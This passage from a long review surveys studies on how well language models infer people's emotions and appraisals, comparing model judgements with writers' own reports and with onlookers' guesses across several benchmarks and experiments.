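By this standard, Claude 3.5 chose the right emotion 62% of the time in the stories about goals and control, compared with 64% for the average participant. GPT-4 scored 89% at inferring what the character had wanted, and people scored 86%. Claude 3.5 did better than people at judging whether the character had felt in control (87% to 73%), but worse at judging whether she had felt safe (61% to 70%). Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised their agreement with people by about seven percentage points on average.

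Gandhi and colleagues conclude that models sometimes predict the most common human judgement better than the average human does. For example, suppose 20 people say how Amy feels, and 12 choose "disappointed" and eight choose "frustrated". Only the 12 agree with the majority of the others, so the human score is 60%. A model that answers "disappointed" scores 100%.

The model doesn't need more insight into Amy than the 20 people have. It only has to give the most common answer reliably, while anyone who reads the story differently from the majority counts as wrong. Amy is fictional and never reported how she felt, so nobody can check whether the majority was right.

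Reliably giving the popular answer is still a skill. The researchers wrote new questions for the study, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Someone who wants to know how most people would interpret a situation might do better to ask one of these models than a stranger. Asking a small group of strangers and taking the most popular answer might work just as well, because this would also filter out unusual readings. But the result provides no evidence that a model could pick out the eight people who would have been frustrated in Amy's place.

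Besides checking models against the most popular human answer, Gandhi and colleagues compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's. They had each model answer every question 20 times, with settings that allowed its answers to vary. The models matched people better than an even split between the options would have, but that is an easy baseline to beat. The match was closest for outcomes and weaker for appraisals, especially safety and expectedness. A model can give answers in roughly the right proportions without being able to predict which person would give which answer.

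### Control, power and the strength of a feeling

Models are best at judging whether an event is pleasant, whether it serves the person's goals and who is responsible for it. They have had much more trouble with control. An early example is *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2023), which gave three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, a questionnaire about stress and coping.

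The questionnaire has 18 stories, each told in three stages. Half describe a loss or failure, such as a close friend who moves away and gradually stops getting in touch. The other half describe conflicts, such as colleagues complaining that "you" avoid difficult work. People feel they have more control over the conflicts than over the losses, and in both kinds of story they feel less in control as things get worse.

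GPT-4's ratings of control also fell as things got worse, but they were about the same for losses and conflicts. All three models rated control lower than the 100 adults who answered the same questionnaire. Yongsatianchot and colleagues suggest that people know from experience how they might deal with a critical colleague, while the models had only a few sentences to go on.

The models' answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they put several questions to GPT-4 at once instead of one at a time, its ratings of control over the conflicts rose as things got worse. Yongsatianchot and colleagues tried eight formats, and none led GPT-4 to match the human pattern for both control and the chance that the situation would improve by itself.

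A larger and more recent test suggests that the problem was not limited to this questionnaire. In *Aware Yet Biased* (2025), Tak, Gratch and Scherer used 5,636 descriptions people had written of their own emotional experiences, in English, French or German. They compared the answers of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 with the writers' own reports of their emotions and appraisals. This is a stricter standard than the ratings of people who have only read a story, although the writers were recalling their feelings, and memory can distort them.

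In *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs*, Tak (2025) reports that both models identified joy and anger very accurately but struggled with shame, fear and irritation. Many of their appraisal ratings were close to the writers' own, and they did equally well on French and German stories when the instructions were in English. But their performance was close to random on appraisals of control and power, which concern how well a person can cope with a situation.

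Claude 3.5 scored 87% on control in the study by Gandhi and colleagues, but that task was much easier because it had only two possible answers and the question revealed both the outcome and the emotion. For example, if Amy is frustrated and not just disappointed, she probably thought she could influence the decision. When a model reads a personal story, it has to use what the writer chose to include to judge how powerful they felt. Tak and Gratch found with another set of personal stories that human readers also find control harder to judge than pleasantness, so part of the difficulty may come from what the stories leave out.

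But missing information cannot easily explain a consistent bias. A second study in *Aware Yet Biased* used material designed to reveal how people differ in their appraisals. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 both appraised situations like someone who is agreeable and good at handling emotions, but who has little power, satisfaction with life or confidence in their own abilities. Adding personality information to the prompt reduced the bias in some cases, but the two models responded differently to the same information.

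A model biased towards powerlessness underestimates how much control someone has over a situation. It may also underestimate how well they will cope and so predict too much distress, an error much like immune neglect.

The study by Yongsatianchot and colleagues provides weak evidence of this. All three models rated the stories as more negative than people did, and these people were only imagining the events. If people's imagined reactions are too extreme, as research on the impact bias often finds, the models' ratings were even further from what people would have felt. The gap may also exist because participants adjusted their answers to suit the researchers, as Yongsatianchot and colleagues suggest. The study cannot settle whether current models overestimate distress, because the models it tested are several generations old and none of its participants went through the events.

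Even a model that names the right emotion can misjudge its strength. An earlier study by Tak and Gratch, *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?*, compared GPT models with people who had described their own memories. According to *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), the models agreed well with people's appraisals but had trouble predicting how intense the emotions were and how people coped. Tak and Gratch later pointed out that the models had no information about what the events meant to the people involved, which appraisal theory considers one of the main influences on how strong an emotion is. In the quiz story, a reader can tell that the student will be unhappy about her grade, but not whether she has wanted to be a doctor since childhood or was already thinking of dropping the course.

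## Do models reason through appraisals or only reach the usual answer?

Suppose a model reads that a student has failed an exam and predicts that she is sad. It could have inferred that the result mattered to her and that she could do nothing about it, and based its prediction on these appraisals. Or it could have learned from its training text that failed exams and sadness often go together. Either process would lead to the same prediction, so a correct prediction does not show that the model used appraisals.

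The difference matters when someone's reaction is unusual. If the student had been hoping for an excuse to drop the course, she might be relieved, but a model that only links failed exams with sadness would still answer "sad".

Researchers have three main ways to investigate whether a model reasons through appraisals or only reaches the usual answer. They can ask it for each step of the inference and check the steps separately. They can change an appraisal in the text and see whether the predicted emotion changes as it should. They can also leave the text alone and change the model's internal representation of the appraisal.

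### Ruling out the simplest shortcuts

A model might get many emotions right just by picking up on emotional words. *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, such as one containing "you blamed me" and one containing "you praised me". But "blamed" is closely associated with anger, and "praised" with happiness.

*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) uses stories without emotion keywords. In one, a man learns that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund in six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the account shows six automatic deposits. A model that responds differently to the two stories must be using the events described. But it could still have learned that theft by a relative goes with rage, without inferring how this man sees the theft.

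A harder test asks about two people who react to the same event in opposite ways. For *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) wrote 1,000 such scenes with the help of a language model. In one, Maya's laptop shows an early acceptance email. Jordan, who thought they were applying as a pair, confronts her about submitting without him. Maya is excited and Jordan is angry, so no single emotion linked to acceptance emails fits both.

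Seven language models averaged 65.3 out of 100 on a score that gives each emotion equal weight, while four specialised emotion classifiers scored between 11.8 and 29.0. One of these classifiers had scored 79.6 on ordinary texts with the same ten emotions, but it had learned to label whole texts, not particular people in them. So the language models must be doing more than matching a text to an emotion.

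The instructions also helped the models by showing which person's emotion was positive and leaving only five options for each person. Even so, the best model, GPT-5.5, relied heavily on "relieved". It recognised 96% of relieved characters but only 20% of joyful ones, and it labelled most of the other joyful characters as relieved. The two human annotators scored 93.0, but they had written the answer key together, so other people would probably score lower.

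### Asking for every step

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of the separate steps. The researchers collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the United Kingdom and the United States. A chatbot asked each person what had happened, what they had wanted and how it had left them feeling, then turned the answers into a short story for the person to correct.

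The writers then explained their appraisals in their own words: how much the event mattered, whether it went as expected, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control and who was responsible. Next, they rated 22 more specific appraisals, such as "This situation is fair and deserved". Finally, they rated how positive and how negative they had felt and chose all the emotions that applied from a list of 20.

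For 500 of the stories, five other people read the text and answered the same questions the way they thought the writer would. Six models did the same for all 1,000. The table compares the human observers with three of the models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and PsyLLM, a smaller model trained on counselling dialogues. The errors are normalised root-mean-square errors. The label scores range from 0 to 1. They rise for choosing the writer's emotions and fall for choosing others.

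| Compared with the writer's own answers | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | PsyLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Error in strength of positive feeling (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.239 |
| Error in strength of negative feeling (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 | 0.284 |
| Score for positive emotion labels (higher is better) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 | 0.441 |
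| Score for negative emotion labels (higher is better) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.593 |

All three models did better than the observers on everything except positive labels, and that exception depends on the scoring. The table averages the scores of individual stories, but when Sun and colleagues pooled the labels from all the stories, Claude scored slightly higher than the observers on positive labels (0.535 to 0.525).

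The models' advantage may partly reflect random error in the human ratings, since the observers' figures are for individuals rather than the average of all five. The stories also often name the writer's feelings, because the chatbot had asked about them. One person describes watching their basketball team lose and feeling "upset and frustrated". A model could copy these emotions into its answer without considering any appraisals.

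The written explanations of the appraisals are harder to copy. Two evaluators compared the models' and observers' explanations of 100 stories with the writers' own. They judged 57% of Claude's explanations and 45% of the observers' consistent with the writer's. When they had to pick the closest explanation, they chose the observers' 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models fall short at explaining appraisals, but these results only weakly support that. The evaluators picked the same closest explanation only 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

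In one story, a friend's 96-year-old mother died after a long illness, and the writer said that at their age they knew how to deal with death. When asked how the situation had helped or hurt them, the writer said it had done neither. The human observer gave the usual answer, that it hurt because someone they knew had died. Claude used the details of the story and wrote that it "didn't really hurt me personally", which is closer to the writer's answer.

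But PsyLLM had the most accurate appraisal ratings of the six models and the second-worst scores for both positive and negative emotion labels. If its labels depended on its appraisals, we would expect them to be better. However, the models also differ in size and training, so comparing them cannot show how any one of them reaches its answers.

A more direct check is to give a model the appraisals before asking about the emotion. When Sun and colleagues added the writer's own appraisal ratings, most models predicted the strength of the feelings more accurately. When they added explanations the model itself wrote, most did worse. GPT-5.2's score for negative labels fell from 0.63 to about 0.53, below the human observers' score.

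Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' explanations exaggerated people's feelings. For example, the basketball fan said they had no control because they were watching from home, but Claude wrote that the fan felt "completely powerless and frustrated". A model that treats Claude's explanation as evidence about the fan will overestimate their distress.

*PAIR* (2026) describes an AI companion that estimates people's feelings as they talk to it. Prompting the underlying model to consider appraisals reduced its average error in valence, measured against users' own reports, from 1.334 to 1.196. A simpler method that looks up the emotional associations of individual words had an error of 1.679, so the model had most of its advantage over this method even without the appraisal prompt. Considering appraisals can therefore help a model, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps when the model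 has to supply the appraisals itself.

### Changing the appraisals in the text

If a model uses appraisals, changing them should change its predictions. Sun and colleagues looked for cases where a writer and an observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. For example, a writer might have felt in control when an observer thought they were not. The researchers gave a model the story with the writer's explanation of the appraisals, then the same story with the observer's explanation. They correlated the change in the model's ratings with the difference between the two people's ratings. If the model ignored the explanations, the correlation would be near zero.

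The correlations were moderate to strong on most appraisals for Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5, a small model from Alibaba. They were weaker for PsyLLM and Meta's Llama 3.1, and near zero for EmoLLaMa, an older model trained to analyse emotion. The predicted strength of the feelings also changed in the expected direction in every model except EmoLLaMa, most of all when the explanations disagreed about whether the event had helped or hurt the writer. For the emotion labels, the correlations were strongest for whether the event had helped or hurt and how much it mattered, and they were weaker for positive emotions than for negative ones.

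Llama 3.1 and PsyLLM had scored higher than human observers on negative labels, but their predictions changed much less when the appraisals did. Sun and colleagues think this suggests that some models rely on learned associations. Qwen's appraisal ratings, by contrast, were less accurate than the observers' but changed appropriately when the explanations did. Evidently a model can make good use of appraisals it is given even if it is bad at inferring them from a story.

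This method is limited because an explanation can give away the emotion. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) describes a woman who laughs when another guest jokes about a reality show. Two models took her laughter as amusement at first, but recognised that it was covering disdain once they received notes on her appraisals. But the notes described the show as "trashy", so the models hardly had to infer that she disliked it.

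Yeo and Jaidka had tighter control over the appraisals because they wrote the scenarios themselves. In one, John and Bill can each choose to split or steal a prize of $10,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They promise each other they will split. The researchers varied what each man then chose, whether John thought the outcome was fair, and whom he held responsible. Together with two similar scenarios, about a business deal and a relationship, these variations produced 432 short texts.

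Four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, were given a list of six emotions and chose the one John would most likely feel. Their choices matched appraisal theory's predictions 52% to 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. These figures may understate how reasonable the answers were. When John splits and Bill steals, the theory's predictions allow for anger, disappointment or regret, and nobody asked people which they would expect.

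Between versions, the models' ratings of John's emotions changed mainly with the outcome and with whether he thought it was fair. Whom he held responsible made little difference, even to the anger ratings, which should have been highest when John blamed Bill. The models answered correctly when asked whom John held responsible, but they made little use of this information when predicting his feelings.

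Google's Gemma, the most accurate of the four models, rated John as very angry whenever he thought the outcome was unfair, even when he had stolen the whole prize. Someone in that position seems more likely to feel guilty. Appraisal theory does link unfairness to anger, but Gemma applied that link regardless of who had been unfair to whom.

Yeo and Jaidka also tested the reverse inference, from an emotion to its cause. For example, they told the models that John felt very angry and asked what had happened and how he saw it. The models tended to explain anger, disappointment and regret in the same way, by saying that John had split and Bill had stolen. They rarely suggested that both men had stolen, although that would also have left John with nothing. The models inferred that a happy John had got what he wanted, but they did not reliably connect particular emotions with whom he held responsible.

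These results come from one kind of dilemma and from models that are now old, three of them small. The difficulty with responsibility recurs in the newer *CAREBench* results, where models had the most trouble with responsibility, control and certainty. Sun and colleagues note that children also learn to reason about control and responsibility later than about whether an event helps someone. But the stories may also contain less information about these appraisals. Claude still rated whether the writer was responsible more accurately than the human observers did (an error of 0.323 compared with 0.389).

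Emotions also change as events confirm or upset people's expectations. A man who expects his friend to apologise may go from hopeful to angry when she refuses. *Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction* (Wang, Teotia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could follow such changes in four collections of conversations. Including a speaker's expectation in the prompt improved accuracy by up to 2.4%. Including only how the expectation had been violated often made predictions worse. This may be because a violation is hard to interpret without the expectation, just as the friend's refusal would be hard to interpret without knowing that the man hoped for an apology.

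The models predicted the direction of emotional changes better than chance, but they predicted no change too often. Assuming that a speaker still feels as they did a moment ago can produce many correct labels in a calm conversation. That assumption fails when something happens that matters to the speaker, which is when appraisals would be most useful.

### Changing the model's internal representation

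Tak and colleagues changed appraisals inside a model instead of in its text. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers. The researchers used thousands of short descriptions of real events whose writers had rated their own emotions and appraisals. For each appraisal, they searched for a set of weights *v* that could estimate the writer's rating from the numbers *x* in a given layer:

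estimated rating = *v* · *x* + *b*

Here *v* · *x* means multiplying each number in *x* by its weight in *v* and adding the results, and *b* is a constant. The weights also define a direction, and moving *x* in that direction raises the estimated rating, for example of how pleasant the event was.

Appraisals overlap, since unpleasant events are often also unfair, so Tak and colleagues removed the part of *v* that the weights for the other appraisals could account for. They called what remained *z* and added it to the model's numbers while it was reading a description:

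new *x* = *x* + β*z* / |*z*|

Dividing by |*z*|, the length of *z*, standardises the size of the step. The researchers then chose β to set how strongly they raised the appraisal, or lowered it if β was negative.

They did this in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with 16 layers. The model answered "anger" more often when they raised the appraisal that someone else was responsible, and "guilt" more often when they lowered it. Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride. When they raised pleasantness and lowered other people's responsibility together, pride increased and joy disappeared, as the theory predicts for a good outcome that a person brought about themselves.

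These changes worked in the middle layers. In earlier layers they produced emotions that made little psychological sense, and in later ones they had little effect. In a separate experiment on ten models, Tak and colleagues copied the internal activity from one description into the processing of another. The emotion was most likely to transfer when they copied the output of particular components in the middle layers. In a control task, where models named the first word of a text, the important components were in the final layers. Models therefore seem to have a stage of processing that is important for inferring emotion.

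This is the best evidence that appraisals can influence a model's answer, because the text stayed the same. But the direction for an appraisal may also represent emotions. People often get angry when someone else is to blame, so a direction that estimates blame could partly represent anger. Adding it might then make the model answer "anger" without inferring anger from blame. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals. They also studied only descriptions that the model had already labelled correctly, so their results provide little evidence about how it reaches wrong answers.

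It is also unclear how far the result applies to larger models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but representing anger is different from representing an appraisal such as blame. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) adapted their method to small models, where it separated the emotions but did not arrange them by valence. Large and small models may therefore organise emotions differently.

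### Is learned folk psychology a kind of reasoning?

Some researchers think models lack anything like appraisal. In *Emotionally Aligned?*, Hota, Zhang and Jokinen compared models with 106 people on stories written to produce particular appraisals. When OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the strength of anxiety, despair, irritation and rage in four of the stories, its ratings accounted for 61% of the variation in people's ratings. When it had to choose one of the four emotions for each story, its choices accounted for none of the variation in people's choices. Hota and colleagues argue that language models need an explicit model of appraisal to distinguish such emotions. But a model that used appraisals could also confuse rage with despair if it misjudged how much control a character had, so mistakes like these don't show that a model ignores appraisals.

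The other view is that models have learned folk psychology, the everyday beliefs people use to explain one another's feelings. People also rely on these beliefs when they judge someone else, though folk psychology is often presented as an alternative to real reasoning. Yeo and Jaidka describe observers as considering a person's goals and likely view of the event, and combining this with intuitive knowledge, for example that unfairness usually makes people angry. An observer who does this is using appraisals, even without feeling the anger. A model that did the same would be reasoning through appraisals the way people do when they judge others' feelings.

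The larger models seem to reason through appraisals to some extent, but unevenly. They assign different emotions to two people in the same scene, and their predictions change when the appraisals do, which a fixed link between events and emotions cannot easily explain. They make good use of whether an event helps or hurts someone, but the evidence that they use who was responsible for it is much weaker. They also seem better at using appraisals that someone has described than at working them out from a story. For the student who failed her exam, a model will probably predict her reaction much better if she mentions that she wanted to drop the course than if it has to infer this from her missed lectures.

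Even a model that reasoned as well as the best human observer would make the same mistakes people make about feelings. It could correctly infer that someone who has failed a driving test blames herself and badly wanted to pass, but still wrongly predict, as she does, that her disappointment will fade slowly.

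## Do models track what people felt or what onlookers suppose they felt?

Suppose a woman writes that a burst pipe flooded her flat. She remembers feeling calm, but most people who read her account assume she was frantic. A model that also answers "frantic" has predicted the readers' guess but not what she felt. In most stories the writer and readers agree, so a model's answer doesn't show which of them it is tracking. Telling the two apart requires ratings of many real events, both from the people who lived through them and from people who only read about them.

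Besides testing GPT-4 on Skerry and Saxe's vignettes, Tak and Gratch ran a second experiment with such a collection, crowd-enVENT. It contains short accounts of events from the writers' own lives, and its creators took steps to elicit unusual ones. Each writer rated the event from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals and picked one of 12 emotions or "no emotion". Five readers and GPT-4 tried to give the writer's answers from the text alone. The comparison covered 1,200 accounts.

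### GPT-4, the writer and the readers

Tak and Gratch measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

α = 1 − D₁ / D₂

D₁ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same story. D₂ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were randomly assigned to stories. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

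For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference. If a writer rates three events 1, 3 and 5 for unpleasantness and a reader rates them 2, 4 and 5, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, and their average, D₁, is 0.67. Two ratings drawn at random from the six have an average squared difference of 5.33, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/5.33, or about 0.88. The ordinary correlation would be 0.98, because it doesn't account for the reader's ratings being mostly a point higher. Alpha also works for emotion labels and for any number of raters, so Tak and Gratch could use it throughout.

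The table shows four of the 21 appraisals and the average across all 21. The "average reader" is the average of the five readers' ratings.

| Appraisal | Writer and average reader | Writer and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 | Readers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Effort | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Predictability of the consequences | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
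| Acceptance of the consequences | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the writer on 20 of the 21 appraisals. The exception was whether the writer could accept the consequences, on which there was little agreement overall. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 has essentially learned an observer's viewpoint.

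Some of this gap would appear even if GPT-4 inferred the writer's feelings as well as the text allowed. GPT-4 and the readers had only the text, while the writer remembered the event. Guesses based on the same information often agree with each other more than with the truth. Averaging the readers' ratings also removes much of their random error, while the writer gave only one rating per question.

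GPT-4's ability to predict the writer's answers is better judged by comparing it with the readers' ability to do so. On average it did only slightly worse than the readers (0.46 to 0.50), and it did slightly better on six appraisals. It fell furthest behind on whether the writer could foresee the consequences, whether chance controlled the situation and how much attention the writer paid to it, where the readers evidently got something from the texts that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4's emotion labels also agreed more with the readers' most common choice than with the writer's, and it guessed the writer's label about as well as the readers did.

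This was a hard test because it compared GPT-4 with the combined judgement of five people. *CAREBench* compared newer models with individual observers, and the models did better on most measures.

A test that uses readers' ratings as the right answers will overstate how accurately a model predicts people's feelings. On effort, for example, GPT-4 would score 0.72 against the readers' ratings but only 0.48 against the writers' own.

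Because GPT-4 guesses a writer's answers about as well as strangers do, someone who would otherwise ask a few strangers how the writer felt loses little by asking GPT-4 instead. But GPT-4 is unlikely to help much in correcting the strangers, because it tends to make the same guesses. If they all wrongly think the woman in the flooded flat was frantic, GPT-4 will probably agree, making their mistake look better supported than it is.

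Tak and Gratch point out that an observer's viewpoint is sometimes the right one, as when a program that helps people write fiction has to predict how readers will interpret a character. A program for personal therapy instead has to estimate how the client actually feels.

### Reading a storyteller from a transcript

Perhaps readers could get more out of a text than they do. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini the transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. They compared the models with 127 students. Some students read the same transcripts, and others watched the videos, so they could also use the storyteller's face, gestures and tone of voice.

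Given only the words, the models judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as the students did. This was also true when the researchers analysed positive and negative emotions separately. Oded and colleagues infer that words alone can be enough for an accurate judgement, and that people may not make full use of them.

Empathic accuracy is agreement with the storyteller's own report, so this result concerns what people felt rather than what onlookers suppose they felt. That makes it better evidence for the models than a high score against readers' ratings. Surprisingly, the students were no more accurate than the models, even though they could see and hear the storyteller.

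Poor use of the words is only one possible explanation. Random error may have lowered the students' scores, and an average of several students might have done better. The storytellers may also have named their feelings outright, as the writers in *CAREBench* often did. Predicting how someone will react to an event is harder, because there is no account of the reaction to read.

### What viewers felt about films and pictures

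Films and pictures avoid this problem because a model can rate them without reading anyone's account of their feelings. Suominen compared GPT-4 with people who watched short videos and rated their own reactions. One set of videos had 234 clips, most with speech, and 315 raters, and the other had 120 silent clips and 204 raters. Each participant rated 30 to 39 clips on nine or ten emotions, using a scale from 1 to 9. Every clip received ten people's ratings for each of 48 emotions and other qualities of feeling.

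The model, GPT-4.1 (2025), could not process video, so Suominen gave it eight still frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. He asked it the same question as the participants: how much the clip "makes you feel" each emotion. He repeated the question ten times per clip and averaged the answers.

Across all the emotions, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at .71 for the clips with speech and .77 for the silent ones. The correlation was .80 for 300 pictures that 124 other people had rated in an earlier study. Suominen repeated the test in January 2026 with Grok 4.1, a newer model from xAI, and found correlations of .65 for the clips with speech, .68 for the silent ones and .80 for the pictures.

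Unlike in many earlier tests, the models could not have memorised the answers for the videos, because nobody had published those ratings. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of around .9 between GPT-4o's ratings and people's on many scales, but it used well-known sets of words and pictures whose average ratings are public.

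In Suominen's study, GPT-4 gave slightly lower ratings than people for most emotions in the videos, mainly when people reported mild feelings. He suggests that it missed cues such as music and tone of voice. For the pictures, it overestimated arousal by a median of 1.6 points on a ten-point scale and rated valence 1.3 points too low. *Comparing ChatGPT and human ratings of affective images* (2026) also found that ChatGPT rated pictures as less positive than people did. But it underestimated arousal, especially for amusing, frightening and disgusting pictures, so no single correction would fix both sets of ratings.

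Suominen then used the ratings to analyse brain scans of 97 people who had seen the pictures and one of the video sets. For each emotion, he mapped which parts of the brain were more active when its rating was higher. The maps based on GPT-4's ratings closely resembled those based on human ratings, with an average correlation of .91 for the videos and .97 for the pictures. Neuroscientists could therefore save the cost of collecting human ratings. But the result adds little evidence that GPT-4's ratings match what the people in the scanner felt, because any two sets of ratings that largely agree will produce similar maps.

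Unlike the readers of crowd-enVENT, the people in the video study reported their own feelings, so GPT-4 was predicting experienced emotion, and on average it did so fairly well. We can't tell from this study whether its predictions were closer to what viewers felt or to what onlookers would suppose they felt, because nobody asked a separate group to guess how the viewers would feel. The two may hardly differ for a clip of a surgical wound or a first kiss.

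### Why an average is easier to predict than a person

Suominen also checked how well people's ratings agreed with one another. The table shows the median correlation across the 48 emotions.

| Comparison | Clips with speech | Silent clips |
|---|---|---|
| One viewer with the average of the others | .43 | .61 |
| Five viewers' average with five others' average | .62 | .79 |
| GPT-4 with all ten viewers' average | .65 | .79 |

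For more than 90% of the emotions, GPT-4 predicted the average reaction better than a single viewer's own reaction did. Suominen adds that GPT-4 also matched the average better than one group of five viewers matched another. But the second comparison favours GPT-4, because its ratings were compared with an average of ten people, which varies less by chance than an average of five.

A standard result in measurement theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, makes it possible to adjust for this. If the ratings of two individual viewers correlate at *r*, the averages of two groups of *k* viewers should correlate at

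R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the clips with speech, groups of five correlated at .62, which implies that *r* is about .25. The formula then gives about .77 for groups of ten. A new group of five viewers should correlate with the original ten at the square root of .62 × .77, or about .69. GPT-4 reached .65. For the silent clips, the same calculation gives about .84 for a new group of five, and GPT-4 reached .79. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a group of three or four viewers, which is still impressive for a model that saw only eight frames.

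Because individual viewers' ratings correlate only weakly with each other, a model can predict the average rating much better than it can predict one viewer's. If a model knew exactly how the public as a whole feels about every clip and gave that answer for everyone, its ratings would correlate at about .88 (the square root of .77) with the average of ten viewers, but at only .50 (the square root of .25) with the ratings of one viewer. GPT-4's correlation of .65 with the average would fall to about .37 with a single viewer, and the correlation of .79 for the silent clips would fall to about .55.

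These are estimates, since they rely on medians and treat viewers as interchangeable. They also don't show why viewers differ. One person may rate a clip 3 and another 6 because they felt differently, because they use the scale differently, or because one of them was tired. A better model of people's feelings could learn to predict only the first kind of difference. Averaging the ratings removes most of the effect of all three, whatever their proportions.

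A private event, such as a pipe bursting in someone's flat, happens to only one person, so there is no average reaction to compare a prediction with. Her individuality and random error can't be averaged out of her single report.

The owner of a flooded flat also has more at stake than a stranger watching a clip of it. The flood threatens nothing the viewer owns, so most viewers will react in roughly similar ways. The owner's reaction depends on things her account may leave out, such as her insurance, what was on the floor and whether she was planning to move out.

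The choice of films also affects the correlations, because clips that range from disgusting to romantic are easy to tell apart. For the silent clips, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average viewer's at .95 for disgust but only .25 for how focused people felt. If every clip were mildly awkward, the correlations would probably fall even if the model judged each one just as well.

Running a model repeatedly does not reproduce the variety in people's answers. Ogg and colleagues ran each of five models 20 times on the same words and pictures, treating each run as a participant. The models' answers varied less than people's did on every scale. A model asked 20 times how the owner of the flat felt may answer "frantic" almost every time, although some people in her position would be calm.

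### The word the writer chose

Researchers can find unprompted reports of feelings in what people post online. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which the writer had named an emotion after a phrase such as "I feel" or "I am". They hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models to supply it. The hidden words covered 251 emotions, far more than the dozen or so options in most tests.

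In one post, someone with no acting experience has won a film role and worries that the director will find out. The hidden word was "afraid", which was easy to guess because the word "scared" remained in the text.

The best of the large models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose exactly the writer's word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar posts with the answers filled in. Exact matching is a strict standard, so Shu and colleagues also compared the words' associations with eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment, which makes "angry" a match for "furious". GPT-4o matched on all ten associations only 39% of the time without the sample posts and 44% with them.

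GPT-4o may have understood many of the writers whose exact word it missed. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, supplied the exact word slightly more often than GPT-4o when neither was given sample posts. RoBERTa was designed to fill gaps in sentences and is unlikely to understand people better than GPT-4o does, so part of the task must be guessing how people on Reddit phrase things. Nobody asked human readers to fill in the same gaps, so we don't know whether they would have done any better.

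The models overused "anxious", "overwhelmed", "frustrated", "grateful", "ashamed" and "relieved", while the writers more often said they were happy, scared, sad, tired or embarrassed. The models also tended to choose milder words than the writers did, such as "angry" where the writer said "furious" and "afraid" where the writer said "terrified".

In a sample of 1,000 posts, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the writer's exact word 35% of the time, whether it read an extract of about 350 words or the whole post, which averaged about 1,350 words. This suggests that the clues to the writer's choice were either close to the gap or not in the post at all.

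Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's had different emotional associations. Three experts on emotion read each post with both words, without knowing which was the writer's, and chose the one that fitted better. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and found both equally suitable for five. The other 22 posts had no majority.

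When the experts had to choose between the writer's own word for their emotion and GPT-4o's, they chose GPT-4o's slightly more often. They tended to prefer GPT-4o's words for being more specific and closer to the textbook definition of the emotion, and the writers' words for fitting the details of the post.

The experts' preference shows that GPT-4o's answers convince onlookers. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o sometimes understands people's feelings better than they do, because the experts had never met the writers and agreed with one another on only 36% of the posts. Still, someone who writes "sad" may well be disappointed, and might accept the correction. If experts had supplied the answer key, as they do for many other tests, many of GPT-4o's mismatches with the writers would have counted as correct.

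### From today's feeling to tomorrow's

Testing how well a model follows one person's feelings over time requires many reports from that person. SemEval, an annual series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same data, provided such reports in its second task of 2026. US service workers, such as restaurant and bar staff, repeatedly answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of words. Each time, they also rated their own valence from 0 to 4 and their arousal from 0 to 2. The training data contained 2,764 entries from 137 people, most of whom took part for a single two-week period.

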